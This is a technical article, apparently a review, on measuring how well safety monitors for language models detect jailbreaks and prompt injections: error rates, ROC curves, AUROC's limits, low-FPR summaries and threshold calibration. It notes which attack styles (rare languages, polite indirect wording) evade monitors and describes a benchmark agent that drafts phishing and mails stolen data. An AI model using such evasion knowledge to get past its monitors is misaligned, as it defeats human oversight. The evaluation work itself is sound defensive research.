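# Evaluating safety monitors for language models: AUROC, operating points, baselines and simulated test data

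## What a safety monitor outputs and how its errors are counted

A safety monitor reads the inputs to a language model, or the record of an AI agent's actions, and scores each one for how harmful or unusual it appears. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert. The literature also uses "detector" and "guardrail" in much the same sense. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but refusal is unreliable, and attackers write prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bypass it. A monitor adds a second layer of defence, which *Activation Monitoring* calls critical for safe deployment.

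After an alert, some operators block the prompt, some send it to a human reviewer, and some use a fast monitor to select prompts for a slower one to check. *Beyond Linear Probes* combines the fast and slow checks in a single monitor, which stops early on clear cases and uses more computation only on ambiguous ones. The response matters for evaluation because a false alert that adds a second of computing is a much smaller nuisance than one that turns away a customer.

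To evaluate a monitor, researchers run it on inputs whose true class they already know and count its mistakes.

### Kinds of monitor and the scores they return

The crudest monitor is a keyword filter, which holds a list of phrases and returns 1 if the prompt contains any of them and 0 if not. A perplexity filter is a little less crude. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

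perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, so it tracks harm only when attackers write oddly. It is low for ordinary prose and high for the strings of random-looking characters that some automated attacks attach to a request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded request in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The filter caught every prompt that the attack program had produced. It also let through every plainly worded request on the list, because none scored above the threshold, and it flagged about one in ten ordinary harmless prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also predicts that the method will work only on attacks that a human could not read.

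A fine-tuned text classifier learns from labelled examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built theirs by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a class, and then retraining the whole model. Other classifiers, usually called guard models, keep the form of a language model and answer with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard 3 is an example. To turn the verdict into a score, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, computed log P(unsafe) − log P(safe). A score of 0 means that the two verdicts are equally likely, and 2.2 means odds of about nine to one for "unsafe".

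One can also prompt a general-purpose language model instead of training a monitor. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, asked a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a passage contained, for example, violence. McKenzie's group found that models often refused to classify prompts, so they supplied two continuations, one judging the prompt high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converted the likelihoods of the two into a probability. For agents, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, prompted models to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and averaged several ratings of the same step.

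An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input rather than the text itself. Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token in a prompt. In the simplest version, the probe's score is σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation vector, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. McKenzie and colleagues use activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. Because the model computes these vectors anyway, they estimate that a probe uses about six orders of magnitude less computation than a separate language-model monitor. Tillman and Mossing note that a probe takes almost no extra computation to run but may need many labelled examples first, while a prompted model needs no labelled data but takes extra computation on each input.

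The remaining kind, the anomaly detector, learns only what harmless inputs look like. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 safe prompts, described each new prompt by its position among them in three embedding models (programs that turn a text into a point in space), and fitted a statistical model to the safe ones. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood under that model, so a prompt that would be unlikely among harmless ones scores high. The method assumes that attacks have to depart from natural language in order to work. That assumption may hold if departure is measured in a rich enough way, but the AdvBench requests that passed the perplexity filter show that the simplest measure can miss harmful requests.

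A detector described as "fitted to benign data only" can still depend on malicious examples. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduces MTK, a detector that follows a prompt through the model's layers and ranks its nearest benign neighbours in a stored bank of examples. An outlier detector trained only on benign prompts then uses these ranks to flag attacks. But when Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, ran MTK's released code, half of the bank's 1,600 prompts were malicious. The ranks depend on how many of these are closer to the prompt than its benign neighbours, so the outlier detector's features contain information about harmful requests even though its training data contains no attacks.

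### One prompt, then ten

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a Python process?" into a chat model that a linear probe monitors. The model splits the text into tokens and computes its activations as usual. The probe applies its weights to the activation vector at the last token and returns a score of, say, 0.74. The operator has set the threshold at 0.70, so the monitor raises an alert. The alert is false because the user wants to stop a program. Google's machine-learning course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes the same step for a spam filter, where a mail program can't use a raw score of 0.75 until a threshold converts it into "spam" or "not spam".

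Here is that prompt among nine others. The scores are invented.

| Prompt | True class | Score | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a string of odd characters | attack | 0.96 | true positive | true positive |
| Harmful request inside a role-play | attack | 0.88 | true positive | true positive |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | benign | 0.74 | false positive | false positive |
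| Harmful request in polite, indirect words | attack | 0.61 | false negative | true positive |
| Question about a poisoning in a crime novel | benign | 0.52 | true negative | false positive |
| Pasted block of computer code | benign | 0.45 | true negative | false positive |
| Harmful request in a rare language | attack | 0.33 | false negative | false negative |
| Request for a soup recipe | benign | 0.20 | true negative | true negative |
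| Draft of an email to a landlord | benign | 0.11 | true negative | true negative |
| History homework | benign | 0.05 | true negative | true negative |

The last two columns use the four possible outcomes. A true positive is an attack that the monitor flags and a false negative is an attack that it misses. A false positive is a benign input that it flags, and a true negative is a benign input that it leaves alone. Three ratios built from these counts do most of the work in the literature. At a threshold of 0.70 they come out as follows:

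- True-positive rate (TPR, also called recall), the share of attacks that the monitor flags: 2 of 4, or 50%.
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign inputs that it flags: 1 of 6, or about 17%.
- Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks: 2 of 3, or about 67%.

The FPR is the share of benign inputs that trigger an alert. It is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false, but in the table the FPR is 17% and the share of false alerts is 33%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are among the inputs. Attacks make up four in ten inputs in this toy set, a far higher proportion than in ordinary traffic.

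Lowering the threshold to 0.40 lets the monitor catch the politely worded attack, which raises the TPR to 75%. The monitor also flags the novelist and the programmer, which raises the FPR to 50%. Lowering a threshold can only add alerts, so neither rate can fall. Precision, however, can rise or fall. Here it drops to 50%, while raising the threshold to 0.80 would have brought it to 100%. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign input.

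A TPR is almost meaningless without its FPR, since a monitor that flags everything catches every attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives examples from released products. In its tests, the Deepset classifier for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) had a TPR of 99.8% but an FPR of 82.4%. ProtectAI's classifier had a tolerable FPR of 4.2%, but it caught only 8% of the indirect injections and none of the plain harmful requests. The study also tested a prompted language model with four wordings of its instructions. The TPR on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the FPR from 1.4% to 18.9%. Rewording the instructions had much the same effect as moving a threshold.

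Ten prompts are also too few to measure error rates reliably. With six benign prompts, the FPR can only change in steps of one sixth. An operator who accepts false alerts on 1% of harmless traffic needs many hundreds of benign prompts to get a useful measurement. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) used 10,000 benign prompts to set each threshold.

### Three jobs for data

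The table took the scores and the thresholds as given. In practice both come from data, and Tehabsim's group keeps track of this with a compact notation. They write the score of a prompt x as s(x; R), where R is the reference data, and the rule for an alert as

s(x; R) > τ(R, C)

where τ is the threshold and C is the calibration set, a collection of benign prompts that fixes where the threshold goes. R means slightly different things for different monitors. For a fine-tuned classifier or a probe it is the labelled training set, for MTK it is the bank of stored examples, and for a perplexity filter it is fixed or empty. A change in C moves the threshold and leaves every score as it was. A change in R can reorder the scores themselves, so that an attack which used to rank above a given benign prompt now ranks below it, and it shifts the threshold as well.

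Measuring a monitor's errors requires test data that was not used to train it or set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues trained one of their detectors, a linear probe, on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold on 200 curated instructions in one condition and on about 1,000 prompts from real users in another, and measured the FPR on 500 further real-user prompts. If they had set the threshold on those same 500 prompts, the measured FPR would have matched the target however good or bad the detector was.

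Removing exact duplicates is not always enough to separate the training and test sets, because a monitor can score well on a test prompt if it was trained on a very similar one. Tillman and Mossing split one dataset, which has several answers to each question, so that no question appeared in both sets. Mishra and colleagues kept each prompt in the same set as its rewritten versions and near-duplicates.

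The word "calibrated" has two meanings in this literature, and a monitor can be calibrated in either sense without the other. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a calibrated monitor is one whose threshold still gives the intended TPR and FPR. In statistics more broadly, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of inputs that score 0.8 are attacks.

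### Where the test data come from

Simulated data come from a program or model that the evaluator chose. They range from random numbers that the evaluator labels as benign or attack inputs to realistic text written by a language model. For part of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues started from lists of user requests and had a single model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, write both the agent's replies and the output of its tools. No real email account or web page was involved, so a monitor that does well there has done well only on replies and tool outputs written by one model.

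Other evaluators assemble a test set from public datasets. McKenzie's group trained on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. This is a harder and more informative test than held-out synthetic text would be. The test data isn't wholly independent of the training data, because GPT-4o also labelled the test examples, the group dropped those it found ambiguous, and one of the six datasets is itself synthetic. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found high agreement.

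Real traffic means prompts that people sent to a working system for their own reasons. Researchers outside the large companies mostly rely on published collections of real users' chatbot prompts, such as WildChat and ToxicChat. These stand in for an operator's own traffic, so Tehabsim's group calls them "deployment-like". Many evaluations mix sources. For example, Karne set each threshold on WildChat and measured the TPR on harmful requests from three public benchmarks, so the TPR and FPR describe different populations of prompts.

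### A flagged attack and a prevented harm

All of these counts describe how the monitor classified an input, not whether the model would have produced anything harmful. Tehabsim's group interprets its TPR strictly as the share of attack prompts detected, because a manual audit found that the available harm labels did not reliably indicate actionable harm.

Karne measured how much catching harmful requests can differ from preventing harmful answers. He sampled eight replies from Gemma-4-31B to each of 647 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 60 of the requests in their original wording. A monitor that flagged only the other 587 would have a TPR of 91% but would have stopped no harmful answers. When the same requests were worded more indirectly, the model answered 340. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the indirect requests that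 the model refused and 4% of those the model answered, so about six in seven of the requests it flagged would have been refused anyway. The gap varies a great deal between monitors. gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons over a written policy, flagged 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

Karne concludes that catching a request the model would refuse "adds nothing". This is true if we count only harmful answers prevented, but it is a bit too strong in general, since an operator may well want to know which accounts keep sending such requests. Because refusals also prevent harmful answers, the model's own refusal can be treated as a monitor with one fixed threshold. Mishra's group did this on a set of reworded prompts, where the median model refused 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

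Misses also need careful counting, because the share that led to harm depends heavily on who or what decides which replies count as answers. Mishra's group labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and counted everything else as an answer. An audit of 135 such "answers" to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in words that the list didn't contain. Karne used judge models instead of a phrase list, and most of the answers were harmful. The model refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording, and for 297 of these, two graders both found at least one harmful answer.

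For agents, the timing of an alert also matters. In one session of the benchmark by Pramod's group, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 71, after the data has gone out, is still ordinarily counted as a true positive.

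## The ROC curve and the area under it

Each of the two thresholds in the ten-prompt table gave the monitor a different pair of TPR and FPR, called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point that a monitor can reach, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Researchers in psychophysics and radiology used the curve to study how well people tell a signal from noise, or a diseased scan from a healthy one, before machine learning researchers adopted it.

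### Building the curve from ten prompts

When the threshold is above the highest score, the monitor flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the lower left corner. As the threshold drops, the monitor flags one more prompt at a time. If that prompt is one of the four attacks, the TPR rises by a quarter and the curve goes up. If it is one of the six benign prompts, the FPR rises by a sixth and the curve goes right.

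| Threshold moves below | Class of the newly flagged prompt | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | attack | 0% | 25% |
| 0.88 | attack | 0% | 50% |
| 0.74 | benign | 17% | 50% |
| 0.61 | attack | 17% | 75% |
| 0.52 | benign | 33% | 75% |
| 0.45 | benign | 50% | 75% |
| 0.33 | attack | 50% | 100% |
| 0.20 | benign | 67% | 100% |
| 0.11 | benign | 83% | 100% |
| 0.05 | benign | 100% | 100% |

The area under this staircase consists of six columns, one for each benign prompt, and each column is one sixth wide. Their heights are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83.

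The area can also be found by comparing each of the four attacks with each of the six benign prompts, which makes 24 pairs. The two highest-scoring attacks outscore all six benign prompts, the politely worded attack outscores five, and the attack in a rare language outscores three. That is 20 correctly ranked pairs out of 24, or 0.83, which matches the area under the curve. The two numbers must agree because the height of the column over each benign prompt is the share of attacks that outscore it, so the average height is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

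*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists. The area is the chance that a reader finds a random diseased image more suspicious than a random healthy one, and statisticians compute the same quantity in the Wilcoxon (or Mann-Whitney) test. The equivalence holds however the scores are distributed. A monitor that scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. A value below 0.5 means the monitor tends to rank attacks below benign inputs, and reversing its scores would bring the AUROC above 0.5.

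### Ties

A keyword filter returns only 0 or 1, so the two prompts in an attack-benign pair often have the same score. By convention, each tied pair counts as half correct. Suppose the monitor in the table reported only whether a prompt's score had passed 0.70. It would rank 10 of the 24 pairs correctly and 2 wrongly, and the remaining 12 would tie. The AUROC would be (10 + 6)/24, or 0.67. The operating point at 0.70 would stay the same, but the area would drop from 0.83 because the scores would no longer rank prompts that fall on the same side of the threshold. For any monitor with only two possible scores, the AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2.

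Ratings on a short scale are a milder case. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans form 2,958 pairs, and the area was 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, a difference they attributed to the coarse scale. About one pair in ten was tied. Counting those pairs as wrong would have given 0.84 and counting them as right 0.95, so it matters that everyone counts ties the same way.

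Ties also limit where a monitor can operate. If the radiology reader raises an alert only for the top rating, the alerts cover 33 of the 51 abnormal scans and 2 of the 58 normal ones, an FPR of 3.4%. The only stricter threshold flags nothing. The ROC plot still runs straight from the bottom-left corner to that first point, and the area below this line counts towards the AUROC, but an operator could reach a point between the two ends only by flagging a random part of the top-rated cases. A language model that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 may have the same problem at an FPR of 1%. Averaging several ratings or replacing a guard model's verdict with the log-odds of "unsafe" helps because it gives finer scores.

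### What the area leaves out

Halving every score in the ten-prompt table keeps the prompts in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but a threshold of 0.70 now flags nothing. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged, as *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) points out for medical tests. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the threshold in use is good.

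The AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence either. If each benign prompt appeared ten times, the number of pairs would rise to 240, of which 200 would be correct, and the AUROC would stay the same. But at a threshold of 0.70, the monitor would raise 2 true alerts and 10 false ones, and precision would fall from 67% to 17%. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the TPR, would show that drop.

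Third, AUROC barely reflects how well a monitor does at low FPRs. It is the average TPR across all FPRs from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. In the ten-prompt example, 60% of the area lies to the right of an FPR of 50%, where the monitor would flag most of the harmless traffic. The range up to an FPR of 1% takes up one hundredth of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area, however well the monitor does there.

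It follows that AUROC puts only a loose bound on the TPR at a low FPR. Suppose the TPR is T when the FPR is a. At best the curve stays at T all the way across the strip and at 100% to the right of it, which makes an area of 1 − a(1 − T). Rearranging gives

T ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/a

At an FPR of 1%, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 or even 0.99 could have a TPR of zero. With an AUROC of 0.995, its TPR must be at least 50%. The TPR also can't exceed AUROC/(1 − FPR), so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 could catch anywhere from none to 96% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%.

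### A Gaussian example

Those bounds come from extreme curves. Assuming a distribution for the scores gives a better sense of ordinary cases. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow the same distribution shifted up by d. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Take a random attack score and subtract a random benign score. The difference has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the pair is in the right order when the difference is positive. So

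AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

To get an FPR of a, the operator puts the threshold at z, the (1 − a) quantile of the benign scores, which means that benign inputs exceed it with probability a. Attacks exceed it with probability

TPR = Φ(d − z)

For an AUROC of 0.95, d/√2 has to be 1.645, so d is 2.33. An FPR of 1% happens to put z at 2.33 as well. The threshold then sits on the average attack score and the monitor misses half of the attacks. Other values follow in the same way:

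| AUROC | d | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the share of attacks that the monitor catches at an FPR of 0.1%, even though the increase looks small on the usual scale.

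This table can't reliably convert a published AUROC into a TPR, because a probe's scores may not be Gaussian. Hanley and McNeil report that Gaussian curves fit data from psychophysics and medical imaging reasonably well, but those data are mostly human observers' judgements. A probe's scores can have long tails or several humps, and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% depends almost entirely on the tail of the benign scores.

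### Equal areas, crossing curves

Even with Gaussian scores, two monitors with the same AUROC can behave very differently if their attack scores are not equally spread out. Keep the benign scores as before and give the attack scores mean m and standard deviation s. The formulas become

AUROC = Φ(m/√(1 + s²)) and TPR = Φ((m − z)/s)

Let the narrow detector have s = 0.5 and m = 1.84, and the wide detector s = 2 and m = 3.68. Both have an AUROC of 0.95.

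| FPR | TPR, narrow detector | TPR, wide detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 62% |
| 1% | 16% | 75% |
| 5% | 65% | 85% |
| 11% | 89% | 89% |
| 20% | 98% | 92% |

The curves cross at an FPR of 11%. The narrow detector gives nearly every attack a moderately high score, but a small share of benign inputs score just as high. The wide detector gives many attacks scores that almost no benign input reaches, but it gives others scores typical of benign inputs. Attack scores can spread out like this when the attacks belong to several families and the monitor recognises some families much better than others. The wide detector is better for an operator who blocks every flagged prompt and so needs a low FPR. The narrow detector is better for an operator who only passes flagged prompts to a second automatic check and can send a fifth of the traffic there.

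ROC curves often cross in practice. David Hand's *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten public datasets, in which a classifier had the best curve throughout on only one dataset. Hand adds that developers tend to improve a classifier in small steps, so they usually compare similar curves, which are likely to cross.

### Summaries for the low-FPR region

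The simplest remedy is to fix a low FPR and report the TPR there. The best-known case for doing so comes from privacy research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attack works like a detector, with training examples as the positives. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple method that labels an example a member when the model's error on it is small. On an image classifier, the method was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But at every FPR below 20% it did no better than chance, and at 0.1% it found no members. Of the 1% of examples where the method was most confident, only 48% were members.

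They contrast this with a hypothetical method that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. Its AUROC is barely above 0.5, lower than that of the method that identified nobody, yet those few people lose their privacy completely. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much width as the range from 1% to 10%. Later work has followed this recommendation, including *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026).

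Only part of the argument applies to safety monitors. A privacy attacker succeeds by exposing one person in a thousand, but a monitor with that detection rate has failed. The point about false positives still applies, because performance at an FPR of 50% is irrelevant to someone who will never operate there. Tehabsim and colleagues cite the privacy work for this reason and evaluate jailbreak detectors at FPR budgets of 1% and 5%, with AUROC as a complement.

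A TPR at one fixed FPR has its own weakness, which is noise. With 1,000 benign test prompts, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to a single false alert, so the measured TPR depends on where one or two unusual prompts happen to score. Partial AUROC is steadier because it averages over a range. It is the area under the curve between two chosen FPRs, and *Combining Biomarkers* gives medical screening, which needs a very low FPR, as a typical reason for using it. The raw number is awkward to read, since the area between 0% and 10% can't exceed 0.1. The usual standardisation, named after the statistician Donna McClish, puts it back on the familiar scale. If P is the area between an FPR of 0 and an FPR of a, then

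standardised partial AUROC = ½ · [1 + (P − a²/2)/(a − a²/2)]

Here a²/2 is the area for a random monitor and a is the area for a perfect one, so the result is 0.5 for a random monitor and 1 for a perfect one.

Partial AUROC still gives most of its weight to the upper end of the range. Between 0% and 10%, nine tenths of the width lies above 1%. A group at Anthropic dealt with this by changing the scale. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared cheap ways of detecting jailbreaks aimed at biological weapons. They plotted the TPR at log-spaced values of the FPR from 0.001 to 0.1 and took the area under that curve, which they call log-space AUROC. They give two reasons: ordinary AUROC is unreliable as a guide to performance at low FPRs, and the TPR at a single FPR is too noisy. Dividing the area by the width of the range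 gives a number between 0 and 1:

log-space AUROC = (1/ln(b/a)) · ∫ TPR(u) du/u, with u running from a to b

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, this is the average TPR when FPRs from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. A random monitor scores about 0.02 on this version, so nobody should compare the values with ordinary AUROCs. Applied to the narrow and wide detectors, the summaries come out like this:

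| Summary | Narrow detector | Wide detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Standardised partial AUROC, FPR 0–10% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Log-space AUROC, FPR 0.1–10% | 0.28 | 0.75 |

The choice of range is a matter of judgement, and its meaning depends on the benign test data. Cunningham and colleagues included harmless prompts from OR-Bench, many of which look harmful, and they expected much higher FPRs on these than on ordinary traffic. A threshold with an FPR of 10% on such a set could be usable in a real product, so their upper limit is less lenient than it looks.

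### Hand's objection

Hand's main complaint goes deeper than crossing curves. He asks what an AUROC amounts to if we treat it as a measure of the losses that a detector causes. For a monitor, let π be the prevalence of attacks and let c, between 0 and 1, be the relative cost of a miss, so that c = 0.9 means that a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alert. The loss at a given threshold is then proportional to

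c · π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − c) · (1 − π) · FPR

Each value of c has a best threshold. When the ROC curve is smooth and concave, that threshold is the score at which a share c of the inputs with that score are benign. With c = 0.9, catching one more attack is worth nine more false alerts, so an operator should lower the threshold until nine out of ten inputs scoring right at it are benign.

Operators rarely know c exactly. A sensible response is to weight the plausible values and average the smallest achievable loss over them. Hand shows that this average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) under one particular weighting. That weighting draws thresholds from the distribution of the detector's own scores, over attacks and benign inputs together. But the value of c that each threshold corresponds to depends on the detector, so AUROC weights the values of c differently for different detectors.

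For example, suppose a test set has equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. Detector X sorts the inputs into two groups of equal size, one with 90% attacks and the other with 10%. Its AUROC is 0.90, and the only costs in Hand's average are c = 0.1 and c = 0.9. Detector Y also makes two equal groups, with 99% and 1% attacks. Its AUROC is 0.99, and the costs are c = 0.01 and c = 0.99. X's AUROC therefore averages over operators for whom one kind of error is nine times as bad as the other, and Y's over operators for whom it is 99 times as bad. But how bad each error is depends on the operator's situation, not on the detector. Hand likens comparing the two AUROCs to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and calling the one with the larger number taller.

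AUROC gives the right order in this example because Y is better however false positives and false negatives are weighted. It always ranks two curves correctly when one lies above the other everywhere. Hand's objection matters when curves cross, because the correct order then depends on the weights.

His replacement, the H measure, uses the same weighting of c for every detector. The default weighting is a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetric hump centred on c = 0.5. He admits this choice is arbitrary, and he advises anyone who knows more about how bad each kind of error is to use weights that reflect it and report the default as well. A monitor for rare and dangerous requests is an obvious case for different weights, because the default assumes that a missed attack and a false alert are most likely to be equally bad, which is hard to believe. H also changes with prevalence, so an operator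 has to estimate how common attacks are before computing it.

### The replies

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, start by conceding nothing about ranking. The chance that a random attack outscores a random benign input means the same thing for every detector, and Hand's argument doesn't touch it. They then defend AUROC as a measure of loss too. Hand assumes that the operator always finds the best threshold for the costs, which they consider too optimistic, because a threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on test data. Suppose instead that c is equally likely to take any value and that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen input, whatever c is. With balanced classes, the expected loss is then

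(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

The costs no longer depend on the detector, so the incoherence disappears. But the model assumes an operator who picks the threshold at random and ignores the costs. Even a perfect detector then has an expected loss of 1/4, because the random threshold is often a bad one. Flach and colleagues are right that real thresholds go wrong, but real operators try to match the threshold to the costs, so this model gives little reason to trust AUROC as a measure of loss. Their criticism of H is stronger. They show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its hump-shaped weighting is no less arbitrary than a flat one.

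Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) answered with a version of the objection that doesn't mention costs. Suppose every score is converted to the probability that the input is an attack, and an operator flags anything above a chosen probability, say 90%. The chance of choosing 90% shouldn't depend on which detector produced the probabilities, but AUROC implicitly makes it depend on the detector.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos also describe a case where AUROC is coherent. If a team can review only a fixed share of all inputs, it flags the highest-scoring ones up to that share, and the threshold can properly differ between detectors. AUROC then averages performance over the possible shares. Many monitors work this way because human reviewers have limited time. But the average treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assumption they call "seldom if ever appropriate". A team that can read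 one prompt in a thousand learns very little from an average that gives half its weight to reading more than half of the prompts.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They recommend AUROC when an unknown but fixed number of cases can receive attention. When each case can be decided separately and the costs are uncertain, they prefer measures that treat the score as a probability and average the loss over a plausible range of costs. They also argue that partial areas have no clear interpretation in terms of decisions. That is a fair criticism of partial and log-space AUROC as measures of loss. But for an operator who knows only that the false-positive budget is between 0.1% and 10%, an average TPR over that range is still much more useful than an average over all FPRs.

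This habit extends beyond AI safety. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy and AUROC were the dominant measures for two-class problems.

### AUROC as a measure of ranking

AUROC is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well a monitor ranks its inputs. A developer choosing which layer a probe should read usually has no threshold or agreed budget yet, and AUROC requires neither. It uses every test input, so a few odd benign prompts change it much less than they change the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, although small differences in AUROC still need a confidence interval or a significance test. It also doesn't depend on prevalence, so adding more benign prompts of the same kind to a test set won't make the monitor look better or worse.

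AUROC also helps explain why a monitor performs poorly. Tehabsim and colleagues read a change in AUROC as a change in how a detector ranks attacks against benign prompts, and a change in the TPR at a fixed budget as a change in what it catches. If a monitor catches few attacks in use but has an AUROC of 0.98 on the same data, its threshold may be too high, in which case lowering it will catch more attacks with few extra false positives. Or a few benign inputs may score as high as most of the attacks, in which case no threshold will give both a high TPR and a very low FPR. The left-hand end of the ROC curve, plotted with a logarithmic FPR axis, shows which explanation is right.

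## Setting the threshold and holding the false-positive rate

An operator can set a threshold without any examples of attacks. The FPR depends only on how the monitor scores benign inputs, so a collection of benign prompts is enough to control it. The threshold then determines the monitor's TPR.

### From a budget to a threshold

The operator starts with a false-positive budget α, the highest FPR it will accept. On a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day, a budget of 1% allows 1,000 false alerts a day. The budget usually depends on how many alerts reviewers can read, or how many wrongly blocked prompts customers will tolerate.

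Next, the operator scores the calibration set C and puts the threshold where a share α of its prompts lie above it. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, this is

τ = Q₁₋α { s(x; R) : x in C }

where s(x; R) is the score, as before, and Q₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, ten prompts may score above the threshold, so τ is the eleventh-highest score.

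The last step is to measure the realised FPR, which is the FPR at this threshold on a separate set of benign prompts, B. If B comes from the same population as C, the realised FPR should be close to α, apart from sampling error. If B comes from the traffic that the monitor will actually face, the operator can use the realised FPR to check whether the monitor will stay within the false-positive budget on that traffic.

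### Thresholds from the wrong data

Skipping the calibration set and picking a threshold from the ROC curve of the test data is a common mistake in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls it a form of "biased parameter selection" and recommends a separate validation set. The bias is usually small when researchers use a large test set to choose a single number. The bigger problem is that an operator can't choose a threshold this way. The guide gives the example of a network intrusion detector, where real traffic is so varied that a threshold chosen on the test curve may give a quite different operating point in use. A separate calibration set doesn't prevent that, but the researcher then reports an FPR measured on data that wasn't used to set the threshold, so it could have missed its target.

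Maximising F1 causes trouble even on fresh data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs it works out as

F1 = 2 · TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

For the Gaussian monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 from the previous section, F1 peaks at 0.88, where the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 14.5%. At an FPR of 1%, where the TPR is 50%, F1 is only 0.66. A developer who maximises F1 therefore delivers a monitor that flags one harmless prompt in seven, or 14,500 a day on the service above. This happens because the test set is balanced, with one benign prompt for every attack, so F1 gives a percentage point of FPR roughly the same weight as a percentage point of TPR. On real traffic, a point of FPR can mean a thousand false alerts a day.

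### The arithmetic of small samples

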